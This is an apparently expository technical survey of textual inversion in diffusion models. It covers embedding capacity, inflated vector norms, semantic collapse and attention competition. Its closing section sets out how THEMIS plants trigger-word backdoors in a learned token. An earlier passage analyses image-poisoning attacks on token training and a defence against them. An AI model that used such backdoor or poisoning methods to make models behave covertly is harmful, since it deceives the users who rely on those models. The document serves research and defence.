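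$$L(\hat v)-\min_{\theta,\,c}L=\underbrace{\Big[L(\hat v)-\min_v L\Big]}_{\text{training}}+\underbrace{\Big[\min_v L-\min_c L\Big]}_{\text{vector}}+\underbrace{\Big[\min_c L-\min_{\theta,\,c}L\Big]}_{\text{model}}$$

None of the three parts of the error can be negative. The training part is the error from imperfect optimisation. The vector part is the extra error from sending everything through one vector and the text encoder. The model part is the error that only new weights can remove. The exact minima can't be found in practice, but experiments can suggest which parts are large.

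Gal and colleagues describe two experiments in their appendix that give some evidence on how well one vector can hold one concept, but don't settle the question. In one, they learned a word as usual and then fine-tuned the image model so that "A photo of S*" would reproduce the theme images better. Shapes improved, but visual artefacts appeared, and at high guidance scales the model stopped following even simple prompts. The shapes may have improved because the original model was unable to draw them, or equally because the new weights made up for a poor vector.

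In the other experiment, Gal and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and computed the starting noise from which it would regenerate a given photograph. This gave more accurate reconstructions than random noise did, so the model could draw those shapes. However, the starting noise consists of thousands of numbers and can itself carry the photograph's outline, so the result does not prove that any text signal could have produced the same shape. At the usual guidance scales, the images lost the photograph's structure when the prompt changed. At lower scales, they kept the outline but followed the prompt poorly.

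Research on concept erasure can show that one vector is enough to evoke a concept, but not that one vector is too little. Erasure methods alter a model so that it no longer draws a concept, such as an artist's style, when a prompt names it. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, describes how textual inversion from a reference image can evoke a concept. If a learned vector brings back an erased concept, the model could still draw it and one vector was enough to evoke it. If the attempt fails, either the vector or the model could be responsible. Erased concepts are also an easy case, since the model's original training included many examples of them but none of the toy cat.

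### More room for the same concept

A cleaner test keeps the model fixed and increases the capacity of the concept's embedding. If the likeness improves, the model could already produce a closer likeness than the single vector allowed.

The U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, which normally all receive the same encoded prompt. *P+* (Voynov, Chu and colleagues, 2023) gave different layers different prompts. The model drew a green cube when the low-resolution layers received "red cube" and the high-resolution layers received "green lizard", and a red lizard when the prompts were swapped. So the low-resolution layers mostly determine what the object is, and the high-resolution layers determine its colour.

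Voynov and colleagues then trained a separate vector for each layer, or 12,288 numbers per concept instead of 768. Training took 500 steps and about 15 minutes, compared with 5,000 steps and about 80 minutes for plain textual inversion on the same two graphics cards. In a user study, 76% of choices favoured the new method for likeness to the subject and 73% for agreement with the prompt. Even when trained on only one image, it matched the subject better than plain textual inversion did with the full set. These results contradict the earlier finding that extra vectors hurt editing, but the two methods use those vectors differently. Gal and colleagues placed theirs side by side, taking up more of the prompt, while each layer in P+ still receives one vector for S*. Voynov and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning the model reproduces subjects more faithfully.

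*A Neural Space-Time Representation for Text-to-Image Personalization* (Alaluf, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) also lets the vector change during denoising. Its method, NeTI, trains a small network that takes the current step and layer and outputs a vector for S*. With 50 steps and 16 layers, it produces 800 different vectors. The network has about 460,000 trainable numbers, roughly 600 times as many as a single vector, and takes up 2 MB.

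NeTI also sends some information around the text encoder. The small network outputs one vector $v_{\text{base}}$ that goes through the encoder $E$ with the rest of the prompt, and another, $v_{\text{pass}}$, that is added to the encoder's output at the position of S*:

$$v^{*}=E(v_{\text{base}})+0.2\,\frac{v_{\text{pass}}}{\lVert v_{\text{pass}}\rVert}\,\lVert E(v_{\text{base}})\rVert$$

Only the values in cross-attention use $v^{*}$. The keys, which determine where in the picture a token has an effect, still use $E(v_{\text{base}})$. The bypass can therefore refine the object's appearance while leaving its position mostly to the prompt.

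Alaluf and colleagues asked 35 participants to rate results from 1 to 5, with a single score covering both likeness and agreement with the prompt. Across 560 ratings per method, plain textual inversion averaged 2.77, P+ 3.15, DreamBooth 3.71 and NeTI 3.97. NeTI scored highest even though, unlike DreamBooth, it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model could apparently already draw most of what people look for in these 16 concepts. The low rating for plain textual inversion must then come largely from the vector or its training.

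In another comparison in the same paper, Alaluf and colleagues gave the small network a constant input, so it output the same vector at every step and layer. The resulting images lacked fine details, which appeared only when the vector could vary with both step and layer. All versions trained a similar network, so the number of trained values does not explain the difference. Having to use the same vector at every step and layer seems to matter more. The evidence is a set of sample images, without scores.

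Better training can make up for some of this. Kim and colleagues compared P+ and NeTI with their own direction-only variant, which uses one vector:

| Method | Trained numbers, SD 1.5 | Likeness, SD 1.5 | Prompt score, SD 1.5 | Likeness, SD 2.1 | Prompt score, SD 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P+ | 12,288 | 0.273 | 0.719 | 0.238 | 0.663 |
| NeTI | about 460,000 | 0.408 | 0.579 | 0.565 | 0.517 |
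| Direction only | 768 | 0.418 | 0.554 | 0.469 | 0.568 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one well-trained vector scores within 0.03 of NeTI on both likeness and prompt-following. On 2.1, NeTI is clearly better at likeness and worse, by a smaller margin, at following the prompt. On both models, P+ follows prompts best but has the weakest likeness. Kim and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves and may have tuned their own method more carefully. Their comparison also leaves out plain textual inversion, so it does not retest the claim that P+ beats textual inversion at both likeness and editing.

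Changing some of the model's weights still helps. When Kim and colleagues trained their vector together with a small LoRA, likeness was 0.568 and the prompt score was 0.635, compared with 0.450 and 0.522 for the vector alone on SDXL. The LoRA run also used a different training objective, so a wider range of images may not explain all of the gain.

Extra tokens in the prompt are simpler than P+ or NeTI and work with any denoiser. Baker (2024), in *BRAT*, added one or three "bonus" tokens beside the main one. If $v$ and $w$ are the vectors of two tokens, the loss includes

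$$0.01\,\cos^2(v,w)$$

which is smallest when the vectors are at right angles. The aim is to stop the tokens from storing the same information twice. Baker trained on three pictures each of 30 subjects, using three combinations of text encoder and denoiser:

| Text encoder and denoiser | Tokens | CLIP image score | CLIP text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, transformer | 1 | 0.605 | 0.279 |
| T5, transformer | 2 | 0.639 | 0.276 |
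| T5, transformer | 4 | 0.629 | 0.267 |
| T5, U-Net | 1 | 0.604 | 0.274 |
| T5, U-Net | 2 | 0.622 | 0.269 |
| T5, U-Net | 4 | 0.658 | 0.264 |
| CLIP, U-Net | 1 | 0.780 | 0.203 |
| CLIP, U-Net | 2 | 0.770 | 0.217 |
| CLIP, U-Net | 4 | 0.805 | 0.210 |

With T5, the bonus tokens improved likeness but slightly weakened agreement with the prompt, which is the usual trade-off. With CLIP, one bonus token slightly reduced likeness, while three improved both likeness and prompt agreement. The single CLIP token was already overfitted, and its images sometimes ignored the prompt completely, so prompt agreement had more room to improve. Baker did not test extra tokens without the right-angle penalty, so the benefit may come simply from having more tokens.

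Extra capacity can also make the likeness worse. Baker tried a separate vector for each of 50 denoising steps. With T5 and the U-Net, the image score fell from 0.604 to 0.468, and with the transformer it fell from 0.605 to 0.516. One likely reason is that each vector gets only a small share of the training. NeTI avoids this problem because one small network produces all its vectors. Longer vectors don't always help either. The language model Llama 2 has vectors several times as long as CLIP's, but when it was the text encoder, training often failed to learn the subject at all.

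*TextBoost* (2024) points out that P+ and NeTI need several passes through the text encoder, while an ordinary prompt needs one. In NeTI, widening the small network's last hidden layer fits the training images better but can make the token harder to edit. Alaluf and colleagues therefore sometimes randomly switched off that layer's later units during training, so that the first units held the most important information. Users can then drop later units to make the concept easier to edit, with some loss of likeness, without retraining it.

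### Noise levels and image regions

How well a vector holds a concept also depends on which parts of the training signal reach it. The clearest evidence comes from research on data poisoning, in which people add a faint perturbation to their pictures to spoil any training on them. Styborski and colleagues studied how six such poisons affect textual inversion, which required finding out when and where a learned vector picks up its content.

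Attention maps were of limited use for this, because the text encoder mixes information between tokens before the denoiser sees it. In their example, the map for the marker at the start of the prompt was bright, while those for "puppy" and "hat" were dim and blurred. They instead replaced one token's vector with random vectors from the dictionary and measured how much the noise estimate changed at each location:

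$$S_n=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{e'}\big\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{n\to e'})\big\rVert^2$$

Here $c$ is the encoded prompt, $c_{n\to e'}$ is the same prompt with token $n$ replaced by $e'$, and the sum inside the norm runs over the channels at one location. Even before training, the map for a new token highlighted the unfamiliar object at noise steps between about 300 and 700, on a scale from 0 (no noise) to 1,000 (pure noise).

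The training signal is also uneven across these steps. At step 0, the input contains no trace of the noise that the denoiser must predict, so the best prediction is zero. At step 1,000, the input is the noise itself, and the denoiser only has to copy it. In both cases the prompt doesn't affect the best prediction, so almost no gradient reaches the learned vector. The gradients are largest at the lower-middle steps, where the picture is still fairly visible.

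Yet these steps are not the most useful ones for likeness. Styborski and colleagues trained vectors on clean pictures using only part of the range of steps. Training on the less noisy half gave a likeness of 0.37, and training on the noisier half gave 0.46, slightly better than the 0.44 from the whole range. Training only on steps above 900 gave just 0.31. On a larger set of 101 concepts, training only on steps from 600 upwards raised likeness from 0.46 to 0.50 and left the prompt score at 0.53. A vector of the same size held the concept better and stayed as editable, so some of the usual error comes from training.

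Alaluf and colleagues tested NeTI by using its vectors for a single denoising step at every step. The vectors from the noisiest steps captured the object's general structure and colours but missed details such as the exact pattern on a teapot. Vectors from later steps captured more of these details, but no single step's vectors captured all of them. A single vector trained on noisy steps probably specifies shape and colour better than fine texture, and the DINOv2 score may reward that.

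Styborski and colleagues also found that, with clean pictures, training reduced the loss mainly inside the object's outline. The object was the same in every picture, but the backgrounds varied, so one vector could do little to predict them. Excluding the background from the loss therefore raised likeness on the 101 concepts only from 0.46 to 0.47.

With poisoned pictures, training instead reduced the loss by the same proportion inside and outside the object. The perturbation altered each colour value by at most 16 out of 256 levels, but it covered the whole image. With the most effective poisons, likeness fell to 0.10. Excluding the background raised the average over all six poisons from 0.21 to 0.36. The full defence compressed the pictures as JPEGs, trained only on steps from 500 upwards and restricted the loss to the object and a narrow margin around it. This raised the average to 0.46,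 as high as ordinary training on clean pictures. The poisons had spoiled what the vector learned, but a vector of the same size could still hold the object when training was focused on it.

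## Why a learned token can override the rest of the prompt

When a token S* is trained on pictures of one dog, the prompt "a painting of S* wearing a santa hat" often produces the dog but leaves out the hat, and sometimes the background as well. A single vector may have too little room for both the dog and whatever lets the token combine with other words. Or it may have enough room but lie in a part of the embedding space that the text encoder and the denoiser handle badly. Giving the token more vectors should bring back the hat if room is the problem, while moving the single vector, without making it larger, should bring it back if placement is the problem.

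### Vectors fifty times too long

In *Directional Textual Inversion*, Kim and colleagues attribute this override to the learned vector's length, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The vectors for ordinary words in CLIP's token table have a length of about 0.4. Vectors from textual inversion often exceed 20 because the training loss doesn't limit their length.

Perera, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models*, found the same inflation in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained ten vectors per token for 20,000 steps. For a particular teapot, the learned vectors were on average more than 50 times as long as those of words that describe teapots, such as "black" or "ceramic". Pictures of the teapot "on a beach" looked very much like pictures of it in a sink. They then generated eight images of each object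 in each of ten settings, and used CLIP to check whether each image matched its own setting better than the other nine. Only 11.8% did, when guessing would give 10%, although the object was right in 97.5% of images.

A word's meaning lies mostly in the direction of its vector. Kim and colleagues found that the entries in CLIP's embedding table closest to "apple" by angle were "apples", "fruit", "peach", "pear" and "egg". When they used Euclidean distance, which also depends on length, the closest entries were an invisible formatting character and fragments such as "altrin" and "lestwe". Training also changes a token's direction. For example, a token for a particular cat moved away from "cat" and "kitten".

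### What a long vector does inside the text encoder

The text encoders in question are pre-norm transformers. Each block normalises a token's vector, computes an update from the normalised version, and adds the update to the original:

$$x^{(\ell+1)}=x^{(\ell)}+F_\ell\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x^{(\ell)})\big)$$

Here $x^{(\ell)}$ is the vector entering block $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the block's attention and other layers. Normalisation rescales every vector to a standard size, so $\mathrm{Norm}(sx)=\mathrm{Norm}(x)$ for any positive $s$. Attention uses only the normalised vectors, so the great length of S* does not directly increase its influence on the other words inside the encoder. It does damage in two less obvious ways.

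The first concerns position. Before the first block, CLIP adds a position vector $p$ to the token's vector. If the token has length $m$ and direction $v$, then

$$\mathrm{Norm}(mv+p)=\mathrm{Norm}\!\left(v+\frac{p}{m}\right)$$

and the effect of position shrinks as $1/m$. At length 20 instead of 0.4, position counts for about a fiftieth as much, so the encoder has little to tell it where in the sentence S* stands.

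The other effect concerns the updates. Because each block computes its update from a vector of standard size, the update cannot exceed some maximum length $B_\ell$, however long the original is. Adding a short vector to a very long one hardly changes its direction. In a single block the angle is at most $\arcsin(B_\ell/\lVert x^{(\ell)}\rVert)$, provided that $B_\ell$ is smaller than the vector's length. Kim and colleagues add up these angles, allowing for the chance that each block shortens the vector by as much as $B_\ell$, and get a limit on the total turning:

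$$\angle\big(x^{(0)},x^{(L)}\big)\;\le\;\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{S}{\lVert x^{(0)}\rVert-S},\qquad S=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}B_\ell$$

If $S=4$, for example, a vector of length 20 can turn by at most $90^\circ\times 4/16=22.5^\circ$ across the whole encoder, and one of length 40 by at most $90^\circ\times 4/36=10^\circ$. A very long vector therefore keeps almost the same direction through the encoder, whatever the prompt contains.

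The limit holds only for vectors longer than $S$, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary word of length 0.4, which may turn a lot or a little. For lengths between $S$ and $1.5S$, the limit is 180 degrees or more, so it has no effect, because two directions are never more than 180 degrees apart.

### Measuring the two effects

To test whether position information is lost, Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict a token's position from the output of the first normalisation. The classifier was always correct for ordinary words. They then multiplied the length of one token's vector by factors of up to 16, and accuracy fell quickly once the vector was longer than normal. For tokens from textual inversion, accuracy was close to zero. The classifier was trained only on vectors of normal length, so the output may still contain some position information that it could not detect. But the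 encoder's own layers were also trained on normal vectors and are probably no better at detecting it.

For the second effect, they measured the angle between each token's vector before and after every block. The long vectors from textual inversion turned by 21.33 degrees per block on average, about a third less than the 33.52 degrees for tokens of normal length, which were trained with the method described below.

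These figures also show that the formal limit explains little at realistic lengths. The smaller of SDXL's two text encoders has 12 blocks, and 12 turns of 21.33 degrees add up to 256 degrees (the turns can partly cancel, so the net change may be much smaller). Since the limit is the sum of the largest possible turn in each block, it is at least 256 degrees here, which rules out nothing because two directions can differ by at most 180 degrees. For a vector of length 20, $S$ would have to be about 15 or more, not 4. The theorem correctly predicts what happens as length grows without bound, but the case against vectors of length 20 rests on the measurements. Even the measured contrast is modest, since a fifty-fold difference in length goes with a 1.6-fold difference in turning, presumably because a short vector soon grows to the size of the updates added to it.

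CLIP's text encoder lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. In "a painting of S* wearing a santa hat", S* can therefore take in "a painting of" but never "hat", however short its vector is. A vector that barely changes direction might well explain why the result is a photograph instead of a painting, but it can't by itself explain the missing hat. The hat must be missing either because the words after S* take too much from S* or because the denoiser attends to S* and neglects those words.

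### Training the direction alone

The remedy in *Directional Textual Inversion* is to fix the vector's length at the average for the encoder's vocabulary and train only its direction. Each training step starts from the gradient of the usual loss $L$ and adds a constant pull towards an ordinary class word such as "dog":

$$h=\nabla_v L-\kappa\mu,\qquad g=h-(h^{T}v)\,v,\qquad v\;\leftarrow\;\frac{v-\eta\,g/\lVert g\rVert}{\big\lVert v-\eta\,g/\lVert g\rVert\big\rVert}$$

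where $v$ is the current direction, $\mu$ the direction of the class word, $\kappa$ the strength of the pull and $\eta$ the step size. The middle formula removes the part of the gradient that would only lengthen or shorten the vector. The last one takes a step of fixed size and scales the result back to length one. The learned vector is then $v$ times the chosen length. It has the same number of entries as before and, strictly speaking, one fewer free number.

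Kim and colleagues compared this method with plain textual inversion, with the CrossInit variant, and with ordinary learned vectors that they shrank to normal length after training. They used the DreamBooth subjects and 40 prompts, with four images per prompt. They again scored the images with DINOv2 and SigLIP.

| Method | SDXL: likeness | SDXL: prompt | SANA 1.6B: likeness | SANA 1.6B: prompt | SANA 4.8B: likeness | SANA 4.8B: prompt |
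|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 0.561 | 0.292 | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.446 | 0.646 |
| Shrunk after training | 0.243 | 0.466 | 0.253 | 0.655 | 0.287 | 0.548 |
| CrossInit | 0.545 | 0.464 | 0.344 | 0.614 | 0.299 | 0.622 |
| Direction only | 0.450 | 0.522 | 0.479 | 0.744 | 0.452 | 0.757 |

On both SANA models, training only the direction improves the prompt score without reducing likeness. On SDXL, it reduces likeness somewhat but greatly improves how well the image follows the prompt. SANA's results are harder to connect with the theory because its text encoder, Gemma, encodes position by rotating vectors inside the attention layers instead of adding a position vector to the token, so the $1/m$ argument does not apply in that form. SANA's gain must come from the direction turning more freely, the pull towards the class word or the different way of training.

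Further runs on SDXL separate some of these causes. With the pull switched off, the prompt score was 0.436, so the fixed length and the new training procedure together accounted for nearly two thirds of the improvement over plain textual inversion. With the pull on and the length fixed at 5.0, more than ten times the normal value, likeness fell to 0.383 and the prompt score to 0.373. Fixing the length at the smallest value in the vocabulary ruined the token, with likeness at 0.030 and the prompt score at 0.074. Small departures from the average length made no visible difference. Likeness also depended on the optimiser, dropping from 0.450 to 0.335 when Kim and colleagues used the standard one and scaled the vector back to the fixed length after every step.

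The choice of class word has a surprisingly large effect. When a vision-language model suggested the starting words in place of the usual class names, likeness on SDXL rose from 0.450 to 0.520, but the prompt score fell from 0.522 to 0.391. This drop cancels more than half of the advantage over plain textual inversion. A more specific description evidently makes the token capture more of the subject's appearance and behave less like a general-purpose noun.

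In the user study, 96 valid participants chose among plain textual inversion, CrossInit and the direction-only method. They picked the direction-only method 67% of the time for following the prompt and 43% of the time for likeness, compared with 33% expected by chance. The likeness result is surprising because plain textual inversion has the best DINOv2 likeness score on SDXL.

*Decoupled Guidance* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested the direction-only method on SDXL with 39 subjects and found that it followed prompts but lost the details of the subject. In the paper's own user study, 31 participants compared it with two other methods and picked it in only 7% of choices about identity. This suggests that a vector of normal length can still represent its subject poorly. It does not contradict the earlier study, because neither of the other methods was plain textual inversion.

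### Drift away from the original word

A long vector can also point in the wrong direction. In *Mitigating Semantic Collapse in Generative Personalization*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) use "semantic collapse" to describe how a learned token gradually loses its starting word's meaning and overrides the rest of the prompt. In their main example, they start the token as "man" and train it on 16 pictures of the actor Henry Cavill with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

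Comparing S* with "man" directly would miss the effect on the rest of the sentence. Bui and colleagues therefore had a language model write 200 varied sentences containing "man", such as one about a man who waits for a bus in heavy rain. They made a second copy of each with S* in place of "man", ran both through the text encoder and measured distances between the results at successive stages of training. If $p_i$ is the encoded sentence with S* and $q_i$ the same sentence with "man", two of their measures are

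$$d_{\text{between}}=\frac1n\sum_{i}\lVert p_i-q_i\rVert^2,\qquad d_{\text{within}}=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2$$

During training, the distance between the two versions grew, and the sentences with S* became more similar to each other. They also moved closer to bare prompts such as "a portrait of a S*". After enough training, a sentence about a bus stop and one about Mount Everest both ended up close to "a photo of S*".

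In the images too, similarity to the actor rose during training and similarity to the rest of the prompt fell, measured over 100 images per prompt. For some prompts, the images also became better pictures of a man. With "writing in a red notebook", the ordinary word "man" tended to give a good notebook and an indistinct man, while the trained token gave a close-up of a face. Bui and colleagues count this as a benefit, which it is for a user who mainly wants the face.

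Their learned vector was only about twice as long as the vector for "man", far short of a fifty-fold increase. This estimate follows from the corrected vector, which they set to 1.5 times the length of the original word's vector and describe as roughly halfway between the original and the learned one. They used a tenth of the learning rate that Kim and colleagues used for textual inversion, which may explain the difference, although Perera and colleagues reached 50 times the normal length at that lower rate over a much longer run. Collapse can thus occur without an enormous vector. At twice the usual length, position still has half its normal influence, so the change of direction probably causes much of the harm.

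The correction works at generation time, without any retraining. It gives the learned vector and the original word's vector the same length and then turns the first part of the way towards the second:

$$\hat v=\frac{\sin\big((1-\alpha)\theta\big)}{\sin\theta}\,\tilde v+\frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\tilde c$$

Here $\tilde v$ and $\tilde c$ are the rescaled vectors for S* and the original word, $\theta$ is the angle between them, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of that angle to rotate through, 0.2 by default. With CLIP scores multiplied by 100, the default raised the prompt score of textual inversion from 26.5 to 27.5 and lowered the image score from 73.5 to 71.1. At $\alpha=0.35$, the prompt score was 28.2 and the image score was 63.6. Averaged over nine objects, the default raised the prompt score by 0.64 points and lowered the image score by 2.34. On ten faces, it raised the prompt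 score by 0.57 and lowered the image score by 2.41.

Those gains are small, come with a noticeable drawback, and were measured on one fairly old model. Changing the vector's length but not its direction kept likeness stable between one and five times the length of the original word's vector, but not outside that range. The correction therefore has to change the direction, which also encodes the actor's face. *MultiCompose* avoids part of the problem by adding a term to the training loss that keeps its tokens near their category from the start.

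In a follow-up, *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization*, the same group (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) looked for a more selective correction. They encoded prompts containing a learned token, then subtracted the encodings of the same prompts with the class word in its place. The differences were similar across very different sentences, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, and most of their variation lay along a few directions. The token therefore adds roughly the same shift to every prompt. Their method encodes the prompt with the ordinary class word in the original text encoder, then adds the average of these shifts, which brings in the subject while keeping the sentence's meaning.

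They tested this on DreamBooth and two other methods that change the model's weights, so the results apply only indirectly to textual inversion. For DreamBooth on nine objects, the prompt score rose from 21.9 to 23.8 with the 2025 correction and to 25.8 with the new one. Likeness rose from 85.5 to 89.5 with the 2025 correction but fell to 78.3 with the new one. Human ratings of identity also fell, from 9.98 to 9.30 for a cat and from 7.63 to 6.76 for a plush tortoise, while ratings for following the prompt rose from 5.0 to 7.5 and from 6.1 to 7.2. Nguyen and colleagues note that likeness scores are higher for images that copy the background and colours of the training pictures. Some of the drop in likeness may therefore come from new backgrounds, but the human ratings suggest that part of the loss is real.

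### Competition for attention

Neither account explains where in the model the hat is lost. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that collapse may also arise in the cross-attention layers or elsewhere in the denoiser, and *Decoupled Guidance* provides evidence that it arises in the cross-attention layers. In those layers, S* can gain attention only if other tokens lose it.

Kim, Shin and colleagues measured how much attention goes to the subject's token in Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 39 subjects and 25 prompts for each. With an ordinary word such as "dog", attention was spread fairly evenly over the prompt. When they replaced only that word with a token from textual inversion, the token took a median of 86% of the attention, and more than 80% in 94% of cases. As training continued, the token's share of attention and the likeness to the subject rose together, while the prompt score fell.

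Swapping the word shows that S* causes the shift in attention. It does not show that the shift causes the missing hat, since both might follow from the same badly placed vector. A better test is to keep the learned vectors and stop them from competing. In *Decoupled Guidance*, the denoiser runs once with S* alone and once with an ordinary prompt, such as "a dog wearing a santa hat", and the sampler combines the two effects:

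$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+\gamma_e\,(\epsilon_{\text{scene}}-\epsilon_\varnothing)+\gamma_f\,(\epsilon_{S^*}-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

where $\epsilon_\varnothing$ is the noise estimate without a prompt and the two $\gamma$ values set the strength of the scene and of the subject. In a final refinement, a mask confines the influence of S* to the subject's part of the picture.

With the learned vectors in one shared prompt, the CLIP text score was 0.275 and the likeness of the subject, cut out from its background, was 0.768. With the same vectors, running the two prompts separately raised these scores to 0.300 and 0.790, and adding the mask raised them to 0.303 and 0.802. The vectors were trained without other words around them, which puts the shared prompt at a disadvantage, but the comparison still shows that a token can represent a subject well without overriding the scene when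 the two don't share the same attention.

### Too little room or the wrong place

Kim, Shin and colleagues also tested the capacity explanation directly by giving textual inversion more tokens. The last row below is their ordinary baseline on the same model and subjects, with one token and three times as much training. Likeness here is a DINO score for the whole image.

| Tokens | Training steps | Likeness | Prompt score |
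|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.539 | 0.296 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.639 | 0.276 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.664 | 0.268 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.673 | 0.266 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.626 | 0.273 |

Adding tokens improved the likeness but made the images follow the prompt less well. In one example prompt, the share of attention going to the subject rose from 89% with one token to 96% with five. Kim, Shin and colleagues conclude that the capacity explanation is false. That seems right for the missing hat, because adding capacity made the problem worse.

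The table is less decisive for likeness, because the extra tokens did help. But the longer run with one token came close to the two-token result on both scores. Much of the extra tokens' benefit in the 1,000-step runs could therefore come from faster learning rather than added capacity. The remaining gain from 0.626 to 0.673 may reflect a real limit on what one vector can hold, though even longer training might have closed that gap.

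Perera and colleagues improved results by restricting the learned vector $e$ to the space spanned by 100 words that describe the object, which has at most 99 dimensions instead of CLIP's 768. The model receives $P(e-\bar e)+\bar e$ instead of $e$, where $P$ projects onto that space and $\bar e$ is the average of those words' embeddings. They also added a small loss that trains the token to distinguish the object from others of its kind. Together these changes brought the vector's length back into the normal range. The share of images with the right setting rose from 11.8% to 45.6%, while the share with the right object fell only from 97.5% to 94.2%.

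So a much smaller space still represented the object, at least well enough for CLIP to distinguish it from the other objects in the test. That is easier than reproducing a teapot's exact pattern, and the restricted tokens sometimes lost details in new settings. More than half of the images still lacked the right setting. A version with the older BERT-style encoder got the setting right in 74.3% of images but the object in only 62.1%, so the choice of encoder also affects the balance between object and setting.

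Limited capacity is a poor explanation for why a learned token overrides the rest of the prompt, because in these experiments a vector of the same size, or with fewer free dimensions, can leave much more of the prompt intact. One vector may still be unable to hold every detail of some subjects. The direction-only method fails on a backpack and a plush bear with intricate details, and limited capacity may be the reason.

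Shrinking a learned vector to normal length after training does not solve the problem. On SDXL, it raised the prompt score from 0.292 to 0.466 but lowered likeness from 0.561 to 0.243. Training had found a direction that produced the dog only when the vector was so long that the encoder could barely turn it. At normal length the encoder turns it further, so the denoiser receives an input that was never tested in training. On the larger SANA model, shrinking lowered the prompt score as well, from 0.646 to 0.548. Blending two learned vectors also suggests that changing the length after training is not enough. With plain textual inversion, Kim and colleagues found no smooth transition from a dog to a teapot even after normalising both vectors, whereas tokens trained at normal length passed through plausible hybrids.

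Yet a good vector of normal length exists. On SDXL, fixing the vector's length from the start of training, even without the pull towards the class word, matched the prompt about as well as shrinking the vector after training, and doubled the likeness. Ordinary training does not find this direction because the loss measures only reconstruction under generic captions, and a very long vector reconstructs the images just as well.

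Some failures remain even when the learned embedding has a normal length. When the prompt describes the subject as purple, wet or cube-shaped, the direction-only method often leaves the subject unchanged. These edits would change features that the token was trained to reproduce, so the conflict does not depend on the embedding's length.

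## How several triggers share one embedding

A token that overrides the rest of the prompt is usually a nuisance, but one that overrides only certain words could be used for censorship. Wu and colleagues built THEMIS to do this. Someone who sells a token for the Eiffel Tower may want buyers to make paintings and app icons of the tower, but not fake news pictures of it burning. A filter in the image model won't prevent the fake pictures, because buyers run the model on their own computers and can choose a version without one. Poisoning the images used to train the token would ruin it for every use.

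THEMIS instead puts the censorship in the learned vector, the only part the seller controls. It makes each censored word trigger a harmless target image, such as the red teapot for "on fire". Every word added to the list is another link between a word and an image that the vector has to hold in addition to the tower.

### Planting the backdoors

THEMIS adds a second part to the usual loss of textual inversion, with one term for each of the $N$ triggers:

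$$v_*=\underset{v}{\arg\min}\;\Big[L_0(v)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_i(v)\Big],\qquad L_i(v)=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}\big\lVert\epsilon_\theta\big(z^{(i)}_t,t,c_\theta(y(v)\oplus\tau_i)\big)-\epsilon\big\rVert^2$$

Here $L_0$ is the ordinary loss on the theme images, $\tau_i$ is the $i$-th trigger, $\oplus$ inserts it into the caption, $z^{(i)}_t$ is a noised target image for that trigger, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the backdoors.

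The trigger words keep their ordinary vectors and the networks stay fixed, so only $v$ can link "on fire" to a teapot. If the networks only added up each word's contribution, "on fire" would change every token in the same way, and adding it to S* would produce a burning tower. The backdoor must therefore depend on how the text encoder and the denoiser combine words. Training optimizes $v$ to produce a tower by itself but a teapot when "on fire" is added.

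At a minimum of the combined loss, the gradients cancel:

$$\nabla L_0(v_*)=-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla L_i(v_*)$$

Unless all of them are zero at the same point, the result is a compromise, and each trigger pulls the vector away from the best place for the tower and for the other triggers. The compromise may still do little harm, because many different vectors can reproduce the tower about equally well. One of the attacks that Wu and colleagues tried is consistent with this. They generated ordinary pictures with a backdoored token and trained the token further on them, without any triggers, for up to 1,400 steps. The backdoor hardly changed, presumably because the theme loss was already so low that it gave almost no gradient. This was an easy test for the backdoor, because they had generated the training pictures with that same token.

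Computing every term becomes expensive for long lists. With ten censored words, training takes about 5.5 times as long as usual. For Stable Diffusion, Wu and colleagues therefore use a random selection of the triggers at each step. For the original latent diffusion model, they draw a theme example with probability $\beta$ and otherwise an example for one randomly chosen trigger. The expected loss per example is then

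$$\beta\,L_0(v)+\frac{1-\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_i(v)$$

which is the original objective, apart from a constant factor, with $\lambda=(1-\beta)/(\beta N)$. At their setting of $\beta=0.5$, the theme gets half of the training however long the list is, while each trigger's share shrinks as the list grows. The target images come out less faithful, but a rough teapot hides a burning tower as well as a perfect one does.

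The experiments used five theme images and two pictures of each target, and ran for 10,000 steps with a batch size of 10. Wu and colleagues also randomly dropped or swapped words in some captions, with probability $\gamma$, so that the token would not depend on a few fixed sentences.

### One trigger

The table below gives the scores for the Eiffel Tower with the single trigger "on fire". The third and fourth columns are for ordinary prompts, and the remaining columns are for prompts with the trigger.

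| Base model | Token | Image score | Text score | Likeness to tower | Match with prompt | Likeness to teapot | Protection success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion | Ordinary | 0.647 | 0.279 | 0.775 | 0.253 | 0.495 | 3% |
| Latent diffusion | Backdoored | 0.624 | 0.269 | 0.528 | 0.206 | 0.693 | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Ordinary | 0.812 | 0.287 | 0.931 | 0.265 | 0.557 | 25% |
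| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Backdoored | 0.813 | 0.280 | 0.543 | 0.231 | 0.711 | 98% |

The pictures resemble the teapot instead of the tower when the trigger is present, but change very little without it. Wu and colleagues tested three more cases, covering sexual images, illegal activity and shocking content. Across all four cases and both models, protection success was 95% to 100%, compared with 2% to 47% for ordinary tokens.

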